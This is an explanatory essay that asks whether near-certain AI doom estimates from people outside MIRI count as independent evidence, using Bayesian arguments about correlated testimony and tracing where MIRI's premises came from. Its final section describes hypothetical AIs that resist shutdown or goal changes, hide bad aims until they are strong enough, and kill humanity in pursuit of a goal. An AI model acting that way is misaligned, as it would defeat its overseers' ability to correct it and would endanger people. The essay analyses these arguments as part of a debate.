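# Are near-certain AI doom estimates from outside MIRI independent evidence?

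## Who outside MIRI gives near-certain estimates, and what do the numbers mean?

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The term dates to at least 2009, when it appeared in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Newspapers picked it up in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and several famous scientists began to warn about the technology. There is no agreed method for calculating it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CNN that people who give an estimate are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

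The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who also started LessWrong, founded it with others in 2000, and it was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. For most of its history, its staff worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. In recent years they have concluded that time is too short for that research, and they now try to persuade governments and the public to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is the "it" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in 2025.

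Yudkowsky's P(doom) usually appears as "above 95%". *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table that the research group AI Impacts last changed in December 2023, lists it as approximately 1, based on a 2022 essay, with an AI "killing literally everyone" as the outcome. He is less confident than the 99.999% that Hinton once attributed to him. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, corrects that figure and says five nines "would constitute an insane degree of confidence".

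Outsiders have a reason to discount MIRI's estimates. Yudkowsky has spent twenty-five years warning about this danger, at an institute he founded for the purpose, and may have talked himself into it. His colleagues presumably joined because they already found him persuasive. Similar estimates from people elsewhere seem to provide a check on this bias. A physicist at MIT and a computer scientist in Kentucky have different training and employers, and if each of them worked the problem out alone, a mistake peculiar to Yudkowsky would not explain why they agree with him.

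Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist in Kentucky, reasons this way about his own estimate. In the Digital Disruption interview *Roman Yampolskiy*, the host asks whether 99.99% is still right, and Yampolskiy replies, "Keep adding nines". He says he keeps meeting people who expect doom "for reasons independent of mine", and that each such meeting logically adds another nine. Each extra nine cuts the chance of survival to a tenth of what it was, which is a large change to base on one conversation. The step could be sound only if those people's reasons are independent of his and of one another's.

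### The estimates at or near 90%

This section uses 90% as the threshold for a near-certain estimate and counts anyone not on MIRI's staff as outside MIRI. The second criterion is loose, since it includes Yampolskiy, who used to be a research advisor to MIRI. Few people meet both criteria, and one of the best-known names on public lists turns out not to. These lists can be wrong because their compilers work from interviews, social media posts and one another's lists.

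Yampolskiy, who teaches at the University of Louisville, has several figures attributed to him, including the highest of anyone. Business Insider reported a 99.9% chance of doom within the next hundred years, based on his 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman introduces him with the figure "99.99 and many more nines". Yampolskiy gave the figure in TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* in response to Elon Musk, whose estimate of around 20% he thought too low. Between the lowest and highest of these figures, the implied chance of survival falls from one in a thousand to one in a hundred million. They can hardly all come from one calculation, and are probably better read as different ways of saying "practically certain". The highest has three more nines than the level described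 as insane on Yudkowsky's own website.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. His figure of above 90% dates from April 2025, when he and three students published a paper proposing that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who approved the first nuclear test after putting the odds of a runaway reaction at slightly under one in three million. The Guardian covered the proposal the following month (archived by News Sniffer as *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*). Tegmark's figure is the probability of losing control of such an AI, and whether everyone would then die is a separate question.

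Connor Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a group that builds open-source language models, and later ran the AI company Conjecture. Compilers of doom estimates credit him with 90% or more, citing a November 2024 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can.) The institute is Tegmark's organisation, so the interview is a small sign that some of these people are closely connected.

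Robert Miles, who makes the most popular YouTube videos on AI safety, does not belong on the list of people with near-certain estimates. A figure of 90–99% has circulated under his name, along with a remark that his "mainline prediction is doom", but these may come from an older interview. When Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show *Doom Debates*, asked him directly in 2025, Miles said that anyone below 10% or above 90% "is overconfident" (Shapira, *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*). Shapira guessed that Miles was in the upper half of that range, and Miles more or less agreed, then stressed how uncertain he was. He also called Yudkowsky "extremely influential" on him, especially at the start, so even a genuine 99% estimate from Miles would have been weak evidence that he had reached it independently.

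Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI, seldom appears on the lists, but Shapira billed a 2026 episode with him as "90% P(Doom) on the Trajectory to ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

David Duvenaud and Andrew Critch are just below the near-certain threshold, both at 85%. Duvenaud is a University of Toronto professor who formerly led a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, and Critch co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is a little lower. In a 2023 statement quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, he put his estimate above 80%, up from about 20% two years before. That statement is poor evidence of what he thinks today, because it is about three years old and his estimate had risen sixty points in the two years before it.

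| Person | Affiliation | Estimate | Date | Outcome or condition | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | University of Louisville | 99.9% to 99.999999% | 2024 | Destruction of humanity; within 100 years for the 99.9% | Lex Fridman Podcast; Business Insider; TweakTown |
| Max Tegmark | MIT; Future of Life Institute | above 90% | April 2025 | Loss of control over superintelligence | News Sniffer |
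| Connor Leahy | EleutherAI; Conjecture | 90% or more | November 2024 | No time frame in the lists | Future of Life Institute |
| Steven Byrnes | Alignment researcher | 90% | 2026 | On the path to superintelligence | Shapira |
| David Duvenaud | University of Toronto | 85% | April 2025 | No time frame in the lists | *Doom Debates* interview |
| Andrew Critch | Center for Applied Rationality | 85% | November 2024 | No time frame in the lists | *Doom Debates* interview |
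| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | above 80% | 2023 | No time frame | If Anyone Builds It |
| Robert Miles | YouTube educator | 10–90% (others report 90–99%) | 2025 | Depends on how people respond | Shapira |

The 90% threshold is a convenience, and it groups together estimates with very different odds. An 85% estimate puts the odds of doom at a bit under six to one, a 90% estimate at nine to one, and a 99.99% estimate at 9,999 to one. Measured in odds, Leahy's estimate is much nearer to Duvenaud's than to Yampolskiy's, though a list of "near-certain" people would group him with Yampolskiy.

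### Different questions behind the same percentage

When Fridman asked for a probability, Yampolskiy first replied, "What's the timeframe?", and Fridman picked a hundred years on the spot. The time frame can change an estimate considerably. Justin Helps, who runs a large science channel on YouTube, gave 70% by 2100 but only 5% by 2040, as Shapira reports in *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*. PauseAI, a campaign group, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that people often leave out the time frame.

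People also mean different things by doom. Some mean that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a future in which humans survive but have no say in it. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave separate estimates for two outcomes. He put 20% on most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. Someone compiling estimates could quote either figure as his P(doom). Yampolskiy told Fridman that he worries about extinction, mass suffering, people losing all purpose, and humans being kept safe like animals in a zoo. A definition of doom that includes all of these will produce a higher number than extinction alone.

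The largest source of confusion is whether a number assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares put the assumption into the title of their book. The arithmetic is short. If S stands for "someone builds superintelligence this century", then

P(doom) = P(doom, given S) × P(S) + P(doom, given no S) × P(no S).

Suppose a woman thinks doom is 99% likely if someone builds superintelligence, that there is a 60% chance of anyone building it this century, and that lesser AI systems carry a 1% risk of catastrophe even if nobody does. Her overall figure is 0.99 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.598, or about 60%. She would answer 99% if asked how likely doom is once a company succeeds, and 60% if asked whether AI will ruin humanity this century. With the same view, she would appear beside Yampolskiy on a list of answers to the first question and in the middle of the field on a list of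 answers to the second.

A man who is sure that superintelligence is coming and gives humanity a 40% chance of surviving it would also answer 60% to the second question. His overall figure matches hers, but he disagrees with her about MIRI's best-known claim. Comparing conditional estimates is therefore a better way to find out who agrees with Yudkowsky, although several people in the table have not published one.

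Even MIRI's president, Nate Soares, falls below the threshold on an unconditional question. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before. He gave 65% to advanced planning systems becoming feasible, 80% to people having strong incentives to build them, 40% to safe ones being much harder to build than dangerous ones, 65% to some of those in use seeking power in harmful ways, 40% to this growing until humanity is permanently disempowered, and 95% to the result counting as an existential catastrophe. These multiply to about 5%, though he later raised his total to above 10%. Soares filled in the same six steps and got 77%, according to AI Impacts. The steps have to average about 96% each to reach that total, and above 98% to reach 90%. Someone who kept Carlsmith's 65% for the first step and was certain of the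 other five would get a total of 65%.

Estimates also depend on how people respond to the danger, though few of those who give numbers say what response they assume. In 2019 the AI researcher Adam Gleave put the chance that AI causes significant harm at 60–70% with no safety work, 30–40% with a middling amount and 10–20% with the best effort. In 2023 Critch gave 80% for humanity not surviving the next fifty years, and 90% or more if there is no major international effort to regulate AI, so whether he passes the threshold depends on which figure is quoted. Miles told Shapira that humanity would be fine if it made all the right choices and finished if it ignored the problem completely. Quoting only the second half of that could easily make him seem nearly certain of doom.

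The estimate from Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, is a real example of the arithmetic above. He puts doom at 40%, and according to his organisation's list, the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". If pausing accounts for 50 of those 60 points, his probability of doom without a pause is 40 out of 50, or 80%. If it accounts for 56, the probability is 40 out of 44, or about 91%, which would count as near-certain even though his published figure is well below Hendrycks's.

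Yudkowsky and Soares dislike single P(doom) numbers because, as they explain on their book's website, readers may mistake people who think the world can prevent catastrophe but won't for people who think it can't. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart from an academic book project, could cause the same confusion. It sensibly sorts estimates by reasoning, but labels its top band "Near-certain — alignment unsolvable". That label would misdescribe anyone who thinks alignment is solvable but expects companies not to wait for the solution.

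### How rare near-certainty is

Of the fifteen people in AI Impacts' table, only Yudkowsky gives an estimate of at least 90% without a special condition, and Critch gives one with a condition. On a longer public list, as of autumn 2026, four of the 39 people are at 90% or above: Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy, Tegmark and Leahy. Both lists probably overstate how common high estimates are, because people who dismiss the idea rarely give a percentage. In a survey of about 2,700 AI researchers, the typical answer was about 5%.

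Most of the well-known people in this debate give far lower estimates. In September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill everyone within a decade, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported their warning alongside earlier estimates of 10–20% from Hinton, up to 20% from Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for things going "really, really badly". Hinton's personal estimate is higher, but still well below 90%. People who warn about AI full time often give estimates in the middle of the range. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, says 70–80%. Shapira describes his own outlook as Yudkowskian and has built a show around the subject, but his estimate in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* is 50%, so a person can evidently accept much of MIRI's argument without accepting its estimate.

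The agreement is therefore among a handful of people, who came to the subject through three kinds of career. Yampolskiy is an impossibility theorist. He argues that nobody can control a superintelligence even in principle, and a few other academics have published similar arguments. Leahy founded AI organisations and worked with the models himself, which might have shown him something that a theorist in Berkeley could not see. Tegmark is a respected physicist, but here he belongs mainly with the campaigners for a pause or a ban. Those campaigners also include people such as Meindertsma, whose headline estimates are lower but whose conditional estimates may be similar.

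## When does agreement between people count as extra evidence?

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, and then learns that five well-informed people all believe it would. How much this should change her estimate depends on how the five came to agree. If each of them reached that view independently, she might reasonably raise it to 96%. If four of them took the view from the fifth, she should raise it only to 25%.

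These numbers come from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Her 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The revision is then one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio of an endorsement is how much more probable the endorsement is if the claim is true than if it is false. If an expert would endorse the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, the ratio is 3. Her endorsement then raises the odds from 1 to 9 (10%) to 3 to 9 (25%). If she were equally likely to endorse the claim whether it was true or false, the ratio would be 1 and her endorsement would not change the odds, however confident she sounded.

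A second endorsement multiplies the odds again, by how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false, given that the first expert has already endorsed the claim. If the two experts' opinions are conditionally independent, the first endorsement doesn't change this ratio, and the second multiplies the odds by the full 3. Two people's opinions are conditionally independent if, for someone who already knew whether the claim was true, learning one opinion would not help predict the other.

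The word "conditionally" is needed because reliable people often agree even when they work apart. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett describes two students, Beth and Chad, who each get five in six yes-or-no logic questions right. Even if they never communicate, they will give the same answer about 72% of the time, because (5/6)² + (1/6)² = 0.72. This correlation is harmless because it comes entirely from both students tending to find the truth. Any correlation beyond that is harmful, for instance if Chad can see Beth's paper.

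The table shows what happens to the woman's 10% in three cases.

| How the five came to agree | Combined likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five conditionally independent endorsements, ratio 3 each | 3⁵ = 243 | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| One endorsement with ratio 3, and four people who only repeat it | 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| One endorsement with ratio 3, and four people who checked the argument but are weak judges of it, ratio 1.2 each | 3 × 1.2⁴ = 6.2 | 0.69 to 1 | 41% |

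These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much more likely Max Tegmark or Connor Leahy would be to expect doom if it were coming than if it were not, and their judgment can't be tested on past cases because there has never been a superintelligence.

The same arithmetic applies when Roman Yampolskiy adds a nine to his doom estimate for each like-minded person he meets. Each extra nine multiplies the odds of doom by ten. To justify that, the person must be ten times as likely to expect doom if it is coming as if it is not, even after Yampolskiy accounts for the people he has already counted. For example, someone who would expect doom 50% of the time in a world heading for it would have to expect it only 5% of the time in a safe one. Yampolskiy probably meets these people because they worry about AI, which makes that standard hard to meet.

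### How much correlated sources are worth

Most groups of experts are somewhere between copying and full independence. The decision analysts Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out what such a group is worth when each member gives a numerical estimate that contains some error. Let n be the number of sources, all equally accurate, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them: 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The n sources are then worth

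n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

The formula follows from how averaging affects errors. If one estimate has an error variance of σ², the average of k independent estimates has a variance of σ²/k, because errors that are too high partly cancel errors that are too low. The average of n estimates whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, because the shared part of the error does not cancel. Setting the two variances equal and solving for k gives k = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

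With five sources and a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent sources. Ten sources with the same correlation are equivalent to 1.56, and a thousand to 1.67. The total never exceeds 1/ρ, which is also about 1.67 here, so no number of these sources is worth as much as two with unrelated errors. Clemen and Winkler found that the value of each further source can drop very rapidly. In this example, a sixth source adds only 0.03, while an equally accurate source with unrelated errors would add 1.

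The formula fits P(doom) only loosely. It assumes that people are estimating a quantity whose true value could in principle show how wrong they were, and nobody can calculate ρ for forecasts of a single event that has not happened. But the ceiling is a good reason not to be impressed by a long list. An estimate from one person in a different tradition could be better evidence than estimates from any number of additional people in the same circle.

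### Can a follower add evidence?

In Barnett's main example, a student stuck on a logic problem peeks at three classmates' answers. Anna wrote that a statement is false, while Beth and Chad wrote that it is true. All three are equally good at logic, so the student should side with Beth and Chad. If he then sees that Chad copied from Beth, he no longer has any reason to prefer their answer to Anna's.

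Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, turned this intuition into a formal argument. He asks the reader to think of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and of a rumour that reaches someone from four people who all heard it from the same place. Let H be the claim, X the guru and Y a follower. The combined likelihood ratio of their two opinions splits into two factors:

When two people, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis H, the strength of their beliefs as evidence for H is [P(X believes H, given H true) / P(X believes H, given H false)] × [P(Y believes H, given X does and H true) / P(Y believes H, given X does and H false)]. The first ratio measures the evidence from X's belief, and the second measures what Y's belief adds once we know X's. Y's agreement is extra evidence for H only if the second ratio is greater than 1, which means that, given X's belief, Y is more likely to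 believe H if it is true than if it is false.

The first factor is the guru's own ratio. A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether or not H is true, so the second factor is 1/1 and his opinion adds nothing. More surprisingly, Goldman argues that someone who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or only 40%, also adds nothing if the percentage is the same when the guru is wrong as when he is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". In Barnett's example, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Chad is right more often than not, and nobody could be sure in advance that he would agree with Beth. But once you have seen Beth's answer, Chad's adds no evidence about which answer is right, because whether he agrees with her depends only on the die.

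Goldman uses this to explain why a large number of creationists would not outweigh a smaller number of evolutionary scientists. He assumes that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders. The same reasoning applies to people who dismiss AI doom. If a thousand researchers think the idea is silly because their supervisors did, their opinions provide about as much evidence as the supervisors' opinions alone.

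Goldman holds that a follower's opinion can count as extra evidence. In his account, Y's agreement with X adds evidence if Y might have avoided X's mistake. That can happen because Y reached the belief without relying on X, or because Y listened to X's reasons, thought of objections that X never considered, and found that they fail.

Mathematicians checking one another's proofs are the clearest case of agreement that adds evidence. Hazlett, in *Preferring Non-Testimonial Belief is a Social Virtue*, imagines a colleague who presents a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. One person might take her word for it, and another might work through the proof. Both will probably agree with her, and neither would have found the proof alone, but only the second could catch a bad step. If he would accept 95% of sound proofs and 5% of flawed ones, his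 agreement has a likelihood ratio of 19, far stronger than any single endorsement in the table, even though he got the entire argument from her.

The weak judges in the table have a ratio of 1.2, as would people who accept 60% of sound arguments and 50% of unsound ones. It takes about sixteen of them to match the one mathematician, and more if they share blind spots. People judging arguments about superintelligence are probably closer to these weak judges than to the mathematician. A trained reader can mark each step of a proof right or wrong, but an argument that a superintelligence would try to seize power rests on premises about a machine that nobody has built. A checker who finds those premises plausible may just share the author's intuitions.

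Two philosophers think Goldman still gives followers too little credit. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects what he calls the "non-independence principle" and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. According to Alexandra's (2014) review of Coady's later book, *What to Believe Now*, Coady's reason is that people can be good at recognising who knows a subject without examining the evidence themselves, an ability he calls meta-expertise. If most climate scientists had simply accepted the conclusions of a few colleagues, their acceptance would still be a reason to believe those conclusions, because climate scientists are good at telling which colleagues to trust.

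A person who hasn't read an argument can still add evidence by agreeing with it, if she can judge whether the person making it is reliable. Suppose an outsider thinks a theorist is equally likely to be a careful thinker or a crank. A careful thinker would endorse the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false, while a crank would endorse it half the time either way. On average, the theorist's endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Now suppose a colleague who hasn't read the argument would take a careful thinker's word 80% of the time and a crank's 40%. If she takes this theorist's word, the endorsement and her agreement together multiply the odds by 0.46/0.14, or about 3.3, so her agreement contributes a factor of about 1.4.

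Her agreement is evidence only because the outsider was unsure about the theorist. If he had already known that the theorist was careful, her agreement would have had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and told him nothing new. She also needs some way to spot a crank. In climate science, qualifications, specialist journals and a long record of results help with that. Nobody has a record of correct predictions about superintelligence, so people may choose whom to trust about it by eloquence or general intelligence, and several of them may be impressed by the same qualities in the same person.

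Coady extends his argument to rumours. People tend to pass on a rumour only if they find it plausible, so he thinks a rumour usually deserves more belief the further it has spread. Alexandra objects that people judge plausibility by what they already believe. Stories that Jews murdered Christian children spread widely in medieval Europe because they suited their hearers' prejudices. Alexandra accepts that workplace rumours tend to be accurate, and to become more accurate as they circulate, but in an office the staff have a stake in the truth, some of them have relevant information, and everyone knows who is unreliable. People who discuss AI doom also have a stake in the truth, but they are much worse placed to find out that a popular claim is false.

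Jennifer Lackey raises a more general objection. In their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on disagreement, Christensen and Lackey (2013) say she argues against the common assumption that several people who disagree with you count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent. In Barnett's account, she distinguishes people who rely on a source autonomously, watching for errors and judging whether the source is reliable, from people who parrot it. If Chad double-checked Beth's answer, or made sure she was good at logic before he copied it, his agreement adds evidence. If he parroted her, it adds none, but Lackey explains this by his irrationality and thinks no special principle about dependence is needed.

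Barnett replies that the value of agreement depends on whether an observer could have predicted it in advance. Suppose Chad double-checks every answer he copies from Beth but has never changed one. He was certain to agree with her, so his agreement is worth no more than blind copying. If he instead finds and corrects half of Beth's mistakes, he is twice as likely to agree with her when she is right as when she is wrong. Beth is right five times in six, so the odds that her answer is right are 5 to 1, and Chad's agreement doubles them to 10 to 1, or 91%. Chad might also check that Beth is reliable, but Barnett points out that he could do this and then be too ill to sit the exam. His good opinion of her would be just as useful to the cheat without his copied answer.

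The three positions are closer than they seem. Under Goldman's second factor, agreement from Lackey's double-checker already counts as extra evidence, and so does agreement from Coady's judge of character, as long as the outsider is uncertain about the source. Much of the disagreement is about which people to call dependent. The remaining question is a factual one about how much less likely each follower would have been to agree if the source had been wrong.

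### Four ways to come to agree

Two people can arrive at the same view by separate discovery, by informed checking, by deference, or by observing the same facts.

Ideally, people who agree would have reached their conclusion separately, but this is rarer than it looks. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each thought of natural selection on his own, but both had read Thomas Malthus on population. Even people who have read nothing in common can lack independence if they reason in the same way. In one of Barnett's examples, millions of people tell a chicken's sex from its strut, and one woman tells it from the chicken's head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say male and she says female, an observer should consider the two about equally likely, because the millions have all used one method, even if each of them discovered it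 alone. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, similarly compares ten identical experts who decide separately to one body of evidence checked ten times. So two people who predict doom from the same line of reasoning may share its mistake even if they have never heard of each other. A mathematical argument that control is impossible and long experience of training AI models would be more like two different methods.

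In informed checking, a person learns of an argument from someone else and then judges it, as the mathematician does with his colleague's proof. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén distinguishes being influenced by someone's arguments (indirect influence) from being influenced by the fact that the person holds the opinion (direct influence). He compares someone under indirect influence to a doctor who gives a second opinion. She knows her colleague's diagnosis but sets it aside and reports only what the symptoms and test results suggest to her. The value of her check depends on how good she is at diagnosis.

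Deference means adopting a belief because someone else holds it, without judging the reasons for it. It comes in degrees. In Hazlett's example, you defer more if you believe that a dog you have never seen is a Labrador because its owner told you than if you meet the dog, suspect that it is a Labrador and have the owner confirm it. You can also defer to people who haven't told you what they believe. In another of his examples, a newcomer sees experienced colleagues walk into a building at mealtime and concludes that it must be the mess hall. Someone might similarly start to expect doom only because several clever people he knows have stopped saving for retirement.

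Deferring to others is often a sensible way to form a belief, though whether people should defer to Yudkowsky in particular is a separate debate. But deference causes problems for anyone who later counts opinions. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example with three people. Adam thinks something is 80% likely, and Beatrice thinks it is 40% likely. Beatrice respects Adam, so she averages the two figures and moves to 60%. Charlie also starts at 40% and wants to average everyone's views. If he uses Beatrice's revised figure, he gets 60% instead of the 53% average of the three original views, because he has counted Adam's view one and a half times. To avoid this, people would have to report both an independent impression, based on their own judgement of the reasons, and an all-things-considered estimate, which also allows for what others think.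 People who publish P(doom) figures almost never say which of the two they are giving.

People can agree without influencing each other because they have seen the same thing. Two doctors who have never spoken may both diagnose anaemia from the same blood test. If the laboratory mixed up the samples, both are wrong. *Combining Overlapping Information*, a paper in *Management Science*, deals with experts whose opinions are dependent because they share some of their information. Many people became more worried about AI after GPT-4 came out. Their agreement is some evidence that they interpreted the event correctly, but they were all reacting to the same event. An outsider who has used GPT-4 and already taken it into account should not raise her estimate again for each person who was alarmed by it.

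One person's estimate can combine all four. Suppose the case for doom needs three premises, and a researcher discovered the first himself, checked the second, and took the third on trust from Yudkowsky. If the third is false, both his argument and Yudkowsky's fail. A near-certain estimate is especially vulnerable to this because it requires near-certainty about every premise it depends on, including any borrowed one.

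### Signs that one view descends from another

Nobody can observe what a person would have believed without MIRI's influence. We can only judge whether their view came from MIRI's by indirect evidence, and each kind can mislead.

The easiest evidence to find is people's own accounts of where they first encountered an idea. Robert Miles, for instance, readily credits Yudkowsky. But people have poor memories of where their ideas came from. An academic may prefer to think he had the idea first, and an admirer may give his hero too much credit. People can also get an idea from a book or a friend without learning where it originated.

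Someone affiliated with or funded by an organisation has had the chance to absorb its views and may have a reason not to contradict them. Yampolskiy, for example, used to advise MIRI. But organisations also seek out people who already agree with them, so a grant or job may result from the belief rather than cause it.

Distinctive shared wording is better evidence of a common source than agreement alone, and shared mistakes are better still. Scholars of medieval manuscripts have long used shared mistakes to trace copying. Two scribes may write the same correct sentence because both had good sources, but if they make the same odd slip in the same place, one probably copied from the other, or both copied from a third. Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence than shared mistakes because a researcher who reached his conclusion alone may later adopt a forum's terms that his readers know.

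When other signs are inconclusive, dates can settle whether someone reached their estimate independently. A paper arguing for near-certain doom would be strong evidence of independent reasoning if it was published before its author had any contact with MIRI or its writings. If someone estimated a 60% chance of doom before contact and 99% afterwards, only the 60% estimate counts as independent. However, early records are often missing, and a person may hold a view for years before writing it down.

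Contact alone proves very little about whether people reached their views independently. In a field as small as AI safety, nearly everyone has met everyone else or read their work, including people who came away unconvinced or, like Liron Shapira, with an estimate far below Yudkowsky's. Contact can even make agreement more trustworthy. Wright describes two experts, Iris and Jill, who can each rule out some of the alternatives to a hypothesis but must talk to each other to rule out enough to accept it.

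Dellsén offered a proof that agreement among experts is a better guide to the truth when the experts are more autonomous, other things being equal. Wright shows that this result depends on which things are held equal. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that five people who work alone will all endorse it 40% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Their unanimous endorsement is then 4 times as likely if the claim is true. Five people who talk to one another will all endorse it more often, say 35% of the time overall instead of 25%. If all the extra agreement occurs when the claim is false, the figures become 40% and 30%, and the ratio drops to about 1.3. If it all occurs when the claim is true, they become 60% and 10%, and the ratio rises to 6. Dellsén assumes the first case by supposing that both groups are equally likely to agree when the claim is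 true, but the second is also mathematically possible.

If someone has been in contact with MIRI, we can judge whether their agreement is extra evidence partly by looking at what else they accepted and rejected. Someone who found a flaw in one of Yudkowsky's arguments, rejected that argument and kept the rest has shown that they can tell some good arguments from bad ones, while someone who has agreed with every claim, including those Yudkowsky later withdrew, has not.

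## Which arguments came from MIRI, and how did they spread?

MIRI's case for near-certain doom has six main premises, and a person can accept some and reject others. Most are older than MIRI. Yudkowsky had much more influence on the step from the premises to an estimate above 90% than on the premises themselves. Someone who had never heard of him could have learned from a 1960 article in *Science* that a machine might pursue the wrong goal too fast for anyone to stop it, but the article gave no reason to think such a machine would almost certainly kill everyone.

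The table sets out each premise and how humanity might survive if it were false.

| Premise | What it claims | A way out if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | An AI can be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal | A superintelligence might work out what is right and do it |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation | An AI with strange goals might leave people alone |
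| Difficulty of instilling values | Nobody knows how to specify human values for an AI or train it to hold them | Developers could give a superintelligence good goals |
| Rapid jump | AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before people can react | People would have time to notice problems and fix them |
| Concealment | An AI with bad aims would behave well until it was strong enough to act on them | Tests on weaker systems would reveal the bad aims |
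| One chance | The first serious failure with a superintelligence would be fatal | Engineers could learn from disasters, as they do with aircraft |

### Where the premises came from

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. The idea goes back at least to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that reason can help people get what they want but can't determine what they want. In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to be moral as well, and he co-founded the institute in 2000 to build one sooner. He changed his mind over the next few years and then spent much of his career arguing that intelligence does not guarantee morality.

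MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction, illustrates the argument for instrumental convergence with an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. A person who tries to switch the AI off or give it a new goal is also an obstacle, since either change would leave the ball at the bottom. The AI would therefore have a reason to resist these people even if it didn't fear death or dislike humans.

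The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the first systematic account of this in 2008, in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Bostrom named it in 2012. But Yudkowsky had already described a clear case in 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*. In his example, an AI trying to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computers to work on it, killing everyone. A standard AI textbook credits a similar example to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field. Omohundro spoke at MIRI's conference in 2007 and served as one of its advisers.

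The argument that it is difficult to instil values in machines predates MIRI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a machine that learns from war games when to launch missiles. He warned that if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". He compared this to *The Monkey's Paw*, a story in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

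Yudkowsky's main addition in the 2000s was the argument that human values have many parts, and that a powerful AI lacking just one of them could produce a worthless future. For example, an AI that valued happiness but not variety might make everyone repeat the same pleasant moment for ever.

MIRI now thinks the more basic problem is that developers can't reliably give an AI any particular goal, good or bad. *The Problem* compares training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but the humans it produced wanted other things, such as sweet and fatty food. That taste once led people to good nutrition and now leads them to junk food. MIRI takes the distinction between choosing the right goal (outer alignment) and getting the AI to adopt it (inner alignment) from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which MIRI supported. MIRI and its associates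 have contributed more to this premise than to any of the other five.

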